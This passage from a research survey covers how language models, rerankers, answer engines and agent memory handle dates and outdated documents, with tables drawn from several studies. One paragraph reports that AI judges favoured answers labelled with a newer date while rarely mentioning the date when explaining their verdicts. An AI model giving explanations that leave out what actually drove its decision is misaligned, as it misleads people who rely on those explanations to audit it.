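The researchers also wrote versions of the prompts that gave the validity boundary, either in a sentence or in a small table. These are the average gaps over the 50 reversals:

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
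| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of the 50 pairs when the prompt gave only dates, and in all 50 when the prompt included the boundary. The two small models improved much less and often failed even when the prompt contained all the information required for a correct answer.

### Why two dates are not enough

The prompts that gave only dates lacked a necessary fact, so the low figures for them may not be due to poor reasoning alone. A document dated 2015 and a question dated 2025 don't show that the rule ended in 2024. To answer correctly, the model has to remember when the rule changed or guess how long such a rule usually lasts.

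Models are poor at guessing how soon an answer will change. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) asked six models how soon the answer to a question was likely to change, with 12 choices that ranged from within an hour to never. Without examples, the models picked the reference choice 29% to 40% of the time, and 60% to 76% of their picks were at most one step away from it. The low scores partly reflect disagreement about the right choice, because a language model produced the reference choices and human annotators confirmed 76% of them in a sample.

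Models' memory is also unreliable, especially for recent changes. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on medical reversals. The models correctly answered 88% to 100% of questions about long-settled reversals, but 61% to 90% of questions about recent ones. The two sets contained different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

Even a model that has learned of a change may not apply it. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on addresses without giving them any documents. At least 20 had learned of the reform, but when a question about an old address didn't mention a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. When the question included a date after the reform, the share of answers giving the new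 province rose, to 100% in the best case.

A bare date thus worked far better here than in the experiment with 50 reversals, probably for two reasons. Phan and Nguyen singled out models that had learned of the reform, so these models could compare the date with the point when the old answer stopped being valid. The prompts also contained no old document supporting that answer.

In Chinese court cases, models erred towards the present, rather than towards the past as they did with Vietnamese addresses. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but a court generally applies the law that was in force when the relevant events took place. A 2023 judgment about a 2016 guarantee may therefore fall under the older law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of such cases and asked which provisions applied. A model scored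 only if it chose both the right provision and the right version of it. Every model scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the older statutes. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from applying the new code to a case that the older law governed.

In separate tests, the same models identified which version of the law a provision came from at least 88% of the time and correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the rules for old and new law. They could supply most of the information they needed but failed to apply it to the dates in the case. The refund chatbot would make the same mistake if it gave 14 days to the customer who bought her coat on 25 June 2025, before the rule changed.

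In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used 312 questions on German statutes to study errors toward both newer and older law. They concluded that a legal AI system should treat a statute's period of validity as a hard constraint. A general preference for new or old information cannot explain both kinds of error. In both, the model doesn't check the relevant date against the period of validity.

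A model can label a document as doubtful and still repeat its advice. Ahmed and colleagues gave two small models the date of each medical document and the evaluation date, and asked whether the advice was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B called 86 of 87 up-to-date documents current and 76 of 87 outdated ones uncertain. When other prompts told it to follow the document, it got 36 of 49 questions wrong in cases where it had called the outdated document uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B called every outdated document superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones, and it answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly. The instruction explains part of this, since a model can obey it however it has labelled the document. But the results show that a correct warning in one step need not affect the answer in the next.

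### Tracing the date through the model

Activation patching gives some evidence of how the large models switch answers at the boundary, when they do. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word and revises these lists in a series of layers. In activation patching, researchers copy the numbers at one place in one prompt into the same place in another and see whether the answer changes.

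Ahmed and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in the evaluation date, so that the document was valid in one and expired in the other. When they copied the model's internal activations at the date from the valid prompt into the expired one, the model's preference moved towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and a difference of 7.82 makes one answer about 2,500 times as likely as the other. Copying in the opposite direction moved the preference towards the current answer.

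Two controls show that the copying procedure doesn't disturb the answer by itself. When the researchers copied the numbers at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, the preference moved by only 0.04 and 0.03 logits. Copying a prompt's numbers back into itself had no effect.

The large effects are less informative than they look because the researchers made this first swap at the lowest layer, where the numbers at the date represent little more than the date itself. Copying them is close to typing the other date into the prompt, and changing the date in the prompt had nearly the same effects, 23.07 and 7.78 logits.

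Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both have 80 layers. The effect of the date became clearly visible at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, only around layer 31 in Llama and layer 55 in Qwen. Attention heads, which carry information from one part of the prompt to another, contributed most to this effect early on.

Ahmed and colleagues used ten items to identify the most influential attention heads, then tested those heads on ten other items. They also tested the heads on two simpler tasks, comparing two dates without any document and deciding whether a number exceeded a threshold. One group of heads in Llama-3.1-70B transferred 39% of the total effect when the model judged whether a document still applied, 36% in the date comparison and 35% in the number comparison. The model seems to compare the evaluation date with the boundary much as it would compare any two numbers,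 without a special mechanism for expired documents.

This evidence comes from at most 20 items per model, which Ahmed and colleagues chose because the model already switched answers on them. The model also chose between only two answers. The experiment therefore describes how a large model succeeds on a simple version of the task. It doesn't show what goes wrong when the model fails, or whether the same heads matter when it writes freely.

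### Comparing the wrong dates

If models mainly compare the dates they are given, they can be good at choosing between two texts and still miss that a single text has expired. Given two dated texts, a model can pick the newer one even if they are only a day apart. To judge whether one old text still applies, it needs the validity boundary, the date when the text stops applying, and neither the text's own date nor today's date provides that.

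Models can also compare dates that have nothing to do with the facts. When Oh and colleagues swapped the collection dates of two versions of a Wikipedia page, as described above, models tended to follow the date that matched the question. The researchers had explained in the prompts what each date meant and that a system can fetch a page after its last revision, so the models had the information they needed to disregard the collection date.

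More explicit instructions hardly helped. On 128 other pages, Oh and colleagues told the models not to use the collection date to choose between versions, and the swap still lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 percentage points. In another variant, they explained that both texts were archived revisions and that fetching an old one later doesn't update it, but accuracy still fell by 42 to 58 points. Renaming the date field or moving it below the text didn't remove the effect either.

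A test with 128 invented records shows that the models were not simply recalling old facts from training. In one kind of record, a fictional company moves its headquarters to another city. Without collection dates, the models chose the right version 97% to 100% of the time, so they could use the revision dates. Adding collection dates and swapping them lowered accuracy by 92 to 96 percentage points.

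The meaning of the date also made little difference. Oh and colleagues compared prompts in which both versions carried the date in the question with prompts in which each version carried a date that suited its contents. Giving both versions the same date lowered accuracy on the later question by 6 to 25 points when the field was a collection date, and by 8 to 25 points when the prompt described the field as an administrative date with no bearing on freshness.

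The researchers chose most of these dates to produce a conflict, so the large losses don't show how often real systems make the error. In a more ordinary test, the date field in both versions gave the actual day the researchers fetched them, at least several months after the date in the question. Accuracy was 4 to 15 points lower than without the field, and the loss was statistically clear in three of the five models. Accuracy also fell when the field contained only the word "unknown", so the presence of an extra field, whatever it contained, may have caused some of the loss.

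Reasoning before answering helped some models much more than others. With reasoning switched on, the swap lowered Qwen3.5-35B's score by 11 points instead of 30, but it still lowered the score of Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model that also reasons first, by 52 points. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which the swap barely affected on Wikipedia pages, both answered every question about the invented records correctly at high effort. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points on those records, mainly because its answers were too long to match the expected wording. Just one of its 256 answers in the harder condition contained only the old value.

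### Where a model gets today's date

Software usually puts the evaluation date in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The model can then repeat the date, but the rest of its answer may not reflect that date.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this at Stanford University in two ways. They asked models for the current year directly. They also had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" suggests that the year is in the past and "will" that it is in the future. The first year for which the present or future tense is more likely than the past tense shows where the model places the present. In 13 models without later training to follow instructions, that year was on average less than a year from the end of the training data.

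The researchers then put a different current year into the system prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. OLMo2-1B, a small model they had trained with a year in its system prompt, named the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7%. For example, when the system prompt set the year to 2058, the model named 2058 but used verbs as if the present were 2030. Qwen3.5-9B named the right year every time, but its verbs matched that year in 1% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B's verbs matched in 53%, the highest figure for any model in the study.

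Many of these target years are far from any date a real system would use, and a verb that is off by one year counts as a failure. Choosing a verb is also very different from deciding whether to trust a document. Still, the study shows that a model can name today's date correctly while other parts of its output follow the date of its training data.

A date in the system prompt can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions with different dates from 2024. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematics. No date was consistently better. A date that raised one model's accuracy above its average for the year did the same for another model about half the time, as expected by chance. The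 date seems to act as a small random disturbance on these questions, since rewording the instructions in the system prompt caused about as much variation.

The difference between the best and worst of many dates is larger than the difference between a typical pair. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) compared pairs of random dates from 2024 to 2026 in six models. Typically, the answers to 6.6% of the questions changed between right and wrong, but these changes largely cancelled out, and the overall score moved by about 2 points.

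This experiment also tested Llama-3.1-8B, which switched between right and wrong answers on 6.3% of questions unrelated to time. Its applicability gap of 0.04 with dates alone is a net change of two answers in 50, which could be the same kind of noise. The gaps of 0.94 to 1.00 with an explicit boundary are far too large to be noise.

Where the date appears also matters. Phan and Nguyen tested 80 addresses that didn't name a province. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models that had learned of the reform still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases. For most models, the same date worked better in the question. With reasoning on and an "as of" date at the start of the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Phan and Nguyen added this comparison after their main experiment and ran each question only once, so the exact percentages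 are less certain than the advantage of putting the date in the question.

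## How retrieval systems rank by date

In a working RAG system, a search chooses the documents that the model reads, whereas researchers chose them in the experiments above. Dates can affect the search's choice in two ways. A language model used as a reranker may have learned during training to prefer newer text, without anyone intending it, or a programmer may have written that preference into the formula that scores documents.

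### Invented dates on a hundred passages

Fang and colleagues tested the learned preference on two collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. They used 53 queries from the 2021 collection and 76 from 2022, all with passages that human assessors had rated for relevance. For each query, a word-matching formula retrieved 100 passages, and a language model sorted them by relevance. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage. The last passage got 1 January 2025, the one above it 1 January 2024, and so on up to 1 January 1926 for the top passage. The same model then sorted the dated passages, using a prompt that asked for relevance and didn't mention dates.

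A model that ignored the dates would leave the list roughly as it was, and a model that sorted purely by date would turn it upside down. The year shift measures how far the top K places moved towards newer dates:

year shift = (1/K) × Σ (year at rank i after − year at rank i before), summed over ranks 1 to K

Before the second sort, the top ten passages were dated 1926 to 1935, with an average of 1930.5. A complete reversal would replace them with passages dated 2016 to 2025, shifting the average by 90 years. The actual shifts ranged from 0.8 to 4.8 years. A single passage moving up from rank 58 to replace the tenth would shift the average by 4.8 years, because replacing a 1935 date with a 1983 one adds 48 years to the total for ten passages.

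A second test used pairs of passages from the 2021 collection that the assessors had rated equally relevant. A model first chose the more relevant of the two. The researchers then dated its choice 1 January 1980 and the other passage 1 January 2025, and asked again. The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the model switched to the other passage, averaged over queries. To save money, they ran this test only on the four models with openly available weights.

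| Model | Year shift in top ten, 2021 queries | Year shift in top ten, 2022 queries | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.2 | 3.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 1.4 | Not tested |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.9 | 4.8 | 25% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.8 | 2.2 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 2.8 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 9% |

On average, a passage moved between 1.8 and 5.3 places in the ranking, depending on the model and the collection, but a few moved much further, in one case by 95 places. Passages generally moved less with the larger models in each family.

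### How much of the movement comes from the dates

Some of this movement may come from random reordering rather than a preference for new text. The researchers gave the oldest dates to the top ten, so any passage that entered the top ten from below made it newer. The year shift for the top ten therefore can't be negative, and even a model that shuffled the list slightly at random would score above zero. Random shuffling would also produce the pattern Fang and colleagues found, in which the upper part of the list became newer, the lower part became older and the middle hardly changed.

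The reversal rate has a similar weakness. The two passages in a pair were equally relevant, so many of the choices must have been close, and adding any text could have changed some of them. A run with the same date on every passage would have shown how often that happened, but the study compared only undated passages with dated ones. Its figures are best read as upper limits on the effect of a newer date.

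*The Silent Judge* (2025) avoids this problem. It tested models as judges, which choose the better of two answers, and showed them each pair with the first answer labeled 2025 and the second 1950, then with the labels swapped. Random instability affects both versions equally, so it cancels out. On a set of factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer label, and Google's Gemini chose it 16 points more often. On creative writing, the differences were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

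These judges graded answers rather than search results, and a 75-year gap is far larger than most gaps between search results. Still, the result supports the direction of the effect Fang and colleagues reported, as do Hu and Ramachandran's tests of stale notes. A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), again found a preference for the label 2025, and the judges rarely mentioned the date when explaining their verdicts. Asking a reranker to explain its ranking would therefore be a poor way to find out whether dates had influenced it.

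The size of the effect in current rerankers is less certain. All seven models in the reranking study date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

The study also measured a preference rather than an error, since the dates were invented, none of the passages was known to be outdated, and assessors had rated both choices in the pairwise test as equally good. The preference becomes harmful when the newer date belongs to a stale page, a case the study didn't include. Still, the results give some reason for concern about useful passages, because reversals were least common between irrelevant passages in all four models. Llama-3-70B reversed 11% of those pairs but 30% of the pairs rated highly relevant, which are the passages a search is most likely to pass on.

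### Adding a half-life to the score

Programmed preferences are easier to inspect. A typical search system turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, and uses the angle between two lists as a measure of how similar the texts are in meaning. This cosine similarity is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. Because it takes no account of age, developers often add a term that does. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, tests a common version:

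score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age / h)

Here α sets the weight of similarity against recency, and h is the half-life, the number of days in which the recency term falls by half. Grofsky's defaults are α = 0.7 and h = 14 days, so a document dated today gets 0.30 from its date, a document 14 days old gets 0.15, and one 28 days old gets 0.075. A new document can therefore outrank a very old one whose similarity is up to about 0.43 higher, since 0.7 × 0.43 is about 0.30.

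The half-life also determines which differences in age affect the ranking. When the customer in the earlier example asks about shoes on 1 December 2026, the outdated refund page is 301 days old by its revision date, and the page with the current rule is 539 days old. With a half-life of 14 days, both get practically nothing from the recency term, and similarity decides between them. With a half-life of one year, the outdated page gets 0.17 and the current one 0.11. The current page would then need a similarity about 0.09 higher to rank first, which is a large gap for two pages that share nearly all of their words. A longer half-life makes the search sensitive to old dates, including the revision date that came from correcting a phone number.

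Grofsky's most informative test used 4,500 descriptions of software flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database. All five queries asked for recent items, such as the latest vulnerabilities to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database request. A description counted as relevant if it contained the name of the flaw.

| Ranking method | Queries with the newest relevant item in the top ten | Share of the top ten that was relevant |
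|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0 of 5 | 84% |
| The 50 most similar items, sorted by date | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| Half-life score, α = 0.7 | 2 of 5 | 76% |
| Half-life score, α = 0.3 | 3 of 5 | 68% |

Ranking with the half-life score retrieved new items that similarity alone missed, but also more irrelevant ones. The second row shows that a date-based reranker can fail even with perfect dates, because for four of the five queries, the newest relevant item wasn't among the 50 most similar, so reordering those 50 couldn't retrieve it. Grofsky got the better results by applying the score to the whole collection. With α = 0.3, this raised the newest description of SQL injection from 50th place to 3rd. But the newest item on privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains extra permissions, rose only from 2,173rd to 104th because its wording was too unlike the query.

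Settings that work on one collection can fail on another. In a log of 849,579 logon and logoff events, the default settings never brought the newest event into the top ten. With α = 0.3 and a half-life of three days, the score succeeded on both test queries. However, the entries had almost identical text, so similarity barely distinguished them and the score mostly sorted events by time.

One test has five queries and the other has two, so a single query changes the result by 20 or 50 percentage points, and Grofsky reports the best settings found on those same queries. The tests also favour ranking by recency, because every query about software flaws asked for the latest items and the dates came from an official database. The tests show how much a half-life can help when the user wants new material and the dates are correct, but they don't measure the loss when an older document is right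 or a date is wrong.

Some systems try to favor newer documents only for queries where recency matters. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) describes a search system for scientific papers that sorts queries into three types and weights age differently for each. The types are topics that are still changing, surveys of a field and foundational work. The system relies mainly on publication dates because the update dates in the collection were too sparse or didn't fit the period in question. Some of its settings made the rankings much worse. The paper attributes this to poor weighting rather than to the dates themselves, which is consistent with Grofsky's experience with the logon events.

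Another method, TempRALM, favours documents dated close to the query rather than the newest ones. *FRESCO* (2026) describes it as adding a time score to the similarity score, with the time score inversely proportional to the gap between the document's date and the query's date. For a query dated 2015, this favours documents from 2015 over newer ones, but for a query dated today, it favours documents with the most recent dates, as a half-life does. Even small gaps matter, because a document dated one day from the query gets twice the time score of one dated two days away.

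The crudest approach uses similarity only for the first search, then sorts the results purely by time. *When Old Facts Return* (2026), a study of stored facts, notes that this can make the results less relevant.

### The same rule with correct and incorrect dates

None of these tests shows what happens when stale documents carry false dates. Ahmed and colleagues did test this, with a reranker that takes the four most similar documents and scores each as follows:

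s = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × normalized year + 0.1 × supersession flag

The normalized year is a document's year scaled from 0 for the oldest in the index (the collection the system searches) to 1 for the newest. The supersession flag is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about replacing earlier guidance, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an index contains three documents. The current text is from 2025 and has a similarity of 0.80 to the question. A stale text from 2021 has a similarity of 0.78, and a third document, from 2020, is about something else. None is flagged as superseded. The first two rows of the table show the scores with correct dates, and the last two show them after a trivial edit changes the stale text's date to 2026.

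| Document | Similarity | Year | Normalized year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | 0.80 | 2025 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Stale text | 0.78 | 2021 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Current text, after the edit | 0.80 | 2025 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Stale text, after the edit | 0.78 | 2026 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The false date raises the stale text's score by 0.40. It also lowers the current text's score by 0.08, because 2025 is no longer the newest year in the index. The content of both texts and their similarity to the query stay the same.

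In this example, the two texts' similarities differ by 0.02, which adds only 0.01 to the gap between their scores, while a one-year difference in date adds 0.08. Two documents on the same subject will often be about this close in similarity, so their ranking will depend on their dates. If the current text contained a sentence explicitly replacing the 2021 version, a supersession flag would raise its score after the edit to 0.92, just above the stale text's 0.89.

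The result can also depend on a document irrelevant to the question. If the third text dated from 1970 instead of 2020, the scale would cover 56 years instead of six, and one year would count for much less. The current text would then score higher after all, by 0.891 to 0.890. Grofsky's score has a related problem in the tests above, because it measures age from the newest date in the collection instead of from the actual day. One document falsely dated a year in the future would make every other document count as a year older, and a half-life of 14 days would then hardly distinguish between them.

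Ahmed and colleagues ran their reranker on all 317 reversals, with one up-to-date and two outdated documents for each. They compared it with a plain search that returned the most similar document. For medicine and law, they also had Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o answer the questions from what each method returned. The table gives the share of answers they counted as poisoned.

| Subject and model | Correct dates: similarity only | Correct dates: with reranker | No dates: similarity only | No dates: with reranker |
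|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

With correct dates, the reranker lowered the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. More than half of the answers in every row were still poisoned. Without dates, the changes were small and none was significant. These percentages appear to cover all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, including those a model would have got wrong without any document, so they aren't directly comparable with the poisoning rates in the previous section.

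A recency rule did much better in an earlier, simpler test, where the up-to-date document had a correct date. It reduced the number of poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to zero for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to zero for a Claude model. Ahmed and colleagues treat this only as proof that the idea can work, not as an estimate of how well it would work in practice.

With incorrect dates, the reranker never selected the up-to-date document in any of the four subjects, so it did worse than ranking by similarity alone. This is unsurprising if the false dates consistently made the outdated documents look newest, because half of the score would then favour the wrong document. In this condition, Ahmed and colleagues measured only which document the reranker chose and didn't have the models answer from it.

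Date errors seem to be less harmful when they don't consistently favour the stale text. When the dates were missing or noisy, the reranker still selected the up-to-date document more often than similarity alone did in all four subjects. The harm therefore depends less on how many dates are wrong than on which documents the errors favour. On real websites, the errors don't all favour documents at random. For example, the corrected phone number on the old refund page favoured the stale text.

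### The age of the pages that answer engines cite

Commercial answer engines such as ChatGPT and Perplexity search the web and write an answer with links. Their developers don't publish the ranking formulas, so outsiders have measured the age of the pages the engines link to. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three answer engines and Google's ordinary search 200 queries asking for product rankings, half about consumer electronics and half about cars. They then looked for a date in the code and text of each page that the engines cited or Google returned.

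| System | Median age, electronics | Pages with a date, electronics | Median age, cars | Pages with a date, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 93% | 148 days | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93% | 162 days | 73% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 63% | 217 days | 43% |
| Google | 130 days | 62% | 493 days | 44% |

In both subjects, the answer engines cited newer pages than Google returned, but this comparison can't establish that language models prefer new pages.

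The medians leave out every page without a usable date. In the searches about cars, this excluded 56% of Google's results but only 27% of the pages that GPT-4o cited. If undated pages tend to be older or newer than the rest, the gap between the systems could be larger or smaller than it looks. The researchers also used the publication date when a page had both a publication and a revision date, so a buying guide first published in 2022 and rewritten last week would count as several years old. If Google returns more guides like this, its results would look older without being more outdated.

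The systems also return different kinds of pages. In a separate set of 300 electronics queries, the same study found that social media and forums made up 34% of Google's results but only 1% of Claude's citations, while independent media and review sites made up 41% of Google's results and 65% of Claude's citations. Review sites publish new articles frequently, so a system that favours them will cite newer pages even if it does not rank by date.

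The time-sensitivity of a question has a large effect on the age of the pages cited. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, studied 614 queries on four Chinese services, Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. The cited pages had a median age of 18 days for queries with high time-sensitivity, 52 days for medium and 101 days for low. Even within a single website, pages cited for the most time-sensitive queries were about 45 days newer on average than those cited for the least. If a comparison used different questions for each engine, the questions alone could therefore produce a large difference in page age.

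Zhen and colleagues also fitted half-lives to the ages of the cited pages. The number of cited pages halved with every 39 days of age for highly time-sensitive queries, and with every 68 days for the least sensitive ones. These half-lives describe the results, whereas the one in Grofsky's formula is a setting, and the services might not use a half-life in their ranking at all. If the web has many more new pages than old ones on a subject, a search that ignored dates would also cite fewer old pages.

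A page's age was almost unrelated to how early the engine cited it within an answer. The differences in age arose when the services retrieved pages and decided which to cite, so at least two components, the search and the model, could be responsible.

Chen and Koudas (2026), two of the researchers who compared the engines with Google, later examined these steps more closely in *What Drives AI Citations?* They sent 651 questions about home internet to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini through the companies' developer interfaces. For ChatGPT, the interface returned the search queries that the model had written and the list of pages the search had found. All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited were in those lists. A model can't cite a new page that its search hasn't found, and it may cite mostly new pages because the search found few older ones.

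The model also affects what the search finds, because it writes the queries. ChatGPT added the current year to 23% of its queries, and Gemini to 2%. A query that contains "2026" will tend to match pages with that year in the title, including old pages whose owners have changed nothing but the year. This match depends on wording and happens before any reranker compares dates.

Of the pages that ChatGPT's search found, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there. An answer engine may therefore cite newer pages than Google returns because it uses a different search. In the data from Chen and Koudas, how often ChatGPT's search returned a page and how high it ranked the page explained 32% of the variation in citations among pages of the same website. Fourteen features of the pages, including their age, together explained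 2.8%. Older pages received slightly fewer citations than newer ones on the same site, but this result didn't hold in all of the researchers' checks.

*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026), a study of business software, also found no stable effect of age. It used about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results. Moore and Dunne work at Discovered Labs, which tracks such citations for clients. Among pages with usable dates, the median age ranged from 5.1 months for Claude to 8.0 months for ChatGPT. The engines differed most on pages about prices, where the median was 3.3 months for Claude and 14.0 months for ChatGPT.

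Moore and Dunne then looked at how a page's age related to the number of citations it received, and split the citations at 1 April 2026. Before that date, older pages received more citations than newer ones on the same website, other things being equal. In April they received fewer. Part of the reason may be that a page published in March had only a few weeks to collect citations in the earlier period, while a page from the previous year had the whole period. This difference could therefore have appeared even if the engines treated both pages alike.

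## How agent memory gives old facts new dates

Search engines rank pages that other people have written and dated. Agent memory software writes its own notes, dates them, and later decides which are current, so an error at one step affects later steps.

Suppose a team moves its weekly meeting to Room A on 3 March 2026 and to Room B on 1 May. The table shows what happens to the fact about Room A in the memory of one team member's agent.

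| Step | What happens | What the software records | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | On 10 March the user mentions that the meeting "moved to Room A last week" | A remark dated 10 March | Room A since 3 March |
| Summarized | On 31 March the software condenses its notes but keeps the words "last week" | A summary dated 31 March | Room A since 3 March |
| Stored | The software saves the summary as the current value | Room A from 31 March | Room A since 3 March |
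| Superseded | On 20 May the user mentions Room B | Room A until 20 May, then Room B | Room B since 1 May |
| Read again | On 2 September the agent opens the minutes from March, which list Room A | Room A from 2 September | Still Room B |

The outdated room now has the newest date in the memory store, even though nobody gave the agent false information. The earlier errors shift a date by days or weeks, but this last one makes the outdated room look current.

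To avoid giving old facts new dates, some memory systems record both when something happened and when they stored it, according to the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026). But *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) points out that the period during which a system treats a fact as current describes only the system's own records, and may not match how long the fact was true. If the system misses a change, it keeps treating the old value as current indefinitely.

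### Recognizing a replacement

To replace Room A with Room B, the software must detect that both statements are about the same meeting. Many systems give each fact a key, such as "weekly meeting, room". When a new value arrives under the same key, the software replaces the old one.

Deng and Sinchaisri tested this on 1,200 requests about details such as meeting times, most of which had changed at least once. With correct keys, none of the prompts contained an outdated value. When the software ignored the keys, 70.3% did, usually next to the current value. When the researchers deliberately made the software miss 5% of the matches, 10.0% of prompts contained outdated values, and when it missed 20%, 37.0% did. Deliberately matching a new value to the wrong fact retired values that were still correct.

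The order in which updates arrived also mattered. When updates to 30% of the facts arrived out of order, the share of prompts that contained the right value and no wrong ones fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting those updates by the time stated in the messages, instead of by arrival time, eliminated the drop.

Matching is much harder in ordinary conversation. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, the language models that assigned keys detected at most 6.2% of the replacements. People also shorten names after the first mention. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested a common method that treats two statements as the same fact if their wording is similar enough. The method ranked the current value first for 85.9% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for 51.3% when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

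A note can also become outdated even when no new note is added. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a memory store in which a one-line note looks the same whether or not a newer record has replaced its source, so an agent can discover the change only by looking up the source.

### Re-reading an old document

Even when the software matches every statement correctly, it may be unable to determine whether the latest one reports a change. Suppose a program's time limit goes from 30 to 60 seconds, and an agent later reads a document that gives the limit as 30. The document may be old, in which case the limit is still 60, or the developers may have reverted the limit to 30.

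*When Old Facts Return* proves that no fixed rule can distinguish these cases using only the values and their order. The rule receives 30, 60, 30 in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. A more capable model would not solve this, because the input lacks the necessary information. The software needs separate evidence of a change, such as a verified record that the developers reverted the setting.

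The experiments used 130 changes that a language model had extracted from bug fixes in open-source Python projects. Each change had an old value, a new value, and a question whose correct answer was the new value. The statements of these values contained no labels such as "old" or "current", so their order of arrival was the only sign of which one applied. Such labels can make a test too easy. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), an earlier study by the same author, found that removing one such label from a benchmark lowered the accuracy of ordinary retrieval by up to 14 percentage points.

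In the ordinary test, the store received all 130 old statements and then all 130 new ones. In the re-reading test, it then received the old statements again, word for word, but the correct answers stayed the same. A stale error is an answer that contains the old value but not the new one.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary test | Stale errors, ordinary test | Accuracy, re-reading test | Stale errors, re-reading test |
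|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 61.5% | 36.1% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| Reranker told to favor recent statements | 59.2% | 41.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sorting search results by recency | 50.8% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 73.9% |
| Temporal memory | 98.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 88.5% |
| Temporal memory with a guard | Not reported | Not reported | 97.7% | 0.8% |

Sorting by recency nearly eliminated stale errors in the ordinary test, but the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions. It probably skipped the rest because the sort filled the prompt with the newest statements on any subject, which pushed out the statement needed to answer. Temporal memory, which retires an old value when a new one arrives for the same fact, avoided this problem and answered nearly every question correctly.

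When old statements were re-read, temporal memory treated each one as a real change and restored the old value. Its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 10.8%, making it worse than plain search.

The guard is a rule that a retired value cannot become current again just because it reappears. It worked in the re-reading test, but it would give the wrong answer after a real revert unless the software also received trusted evidence of the revert. The study did not test any real reverts, because every returning statement in the test was a re-read by design. The 97.7% result therefore applies only where old values never legitimately return.

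Correct storage also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In a separate test on the same 130 questions, the model was 95.4% accurate when its prompt contained only the current value. When the prompt also gave the old value and made clear that the new one had replaced it, accuracy fell to 84.6% and stale errors rose from 0.8% to 14.6%.

These results come from single runs with small models. The 130 changes were the easy cases in a set of 707 fixes, because the extraction software kept only those in which one value clearly replaced another. The author has a commercial interest in the memory system and developed the guard's test after seeing the failure, using the same cases. The study shows how badly a re-read can mislead such a system, but it doesn't estimate how often agents re-read old documents.

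### What consolidation does to a remark

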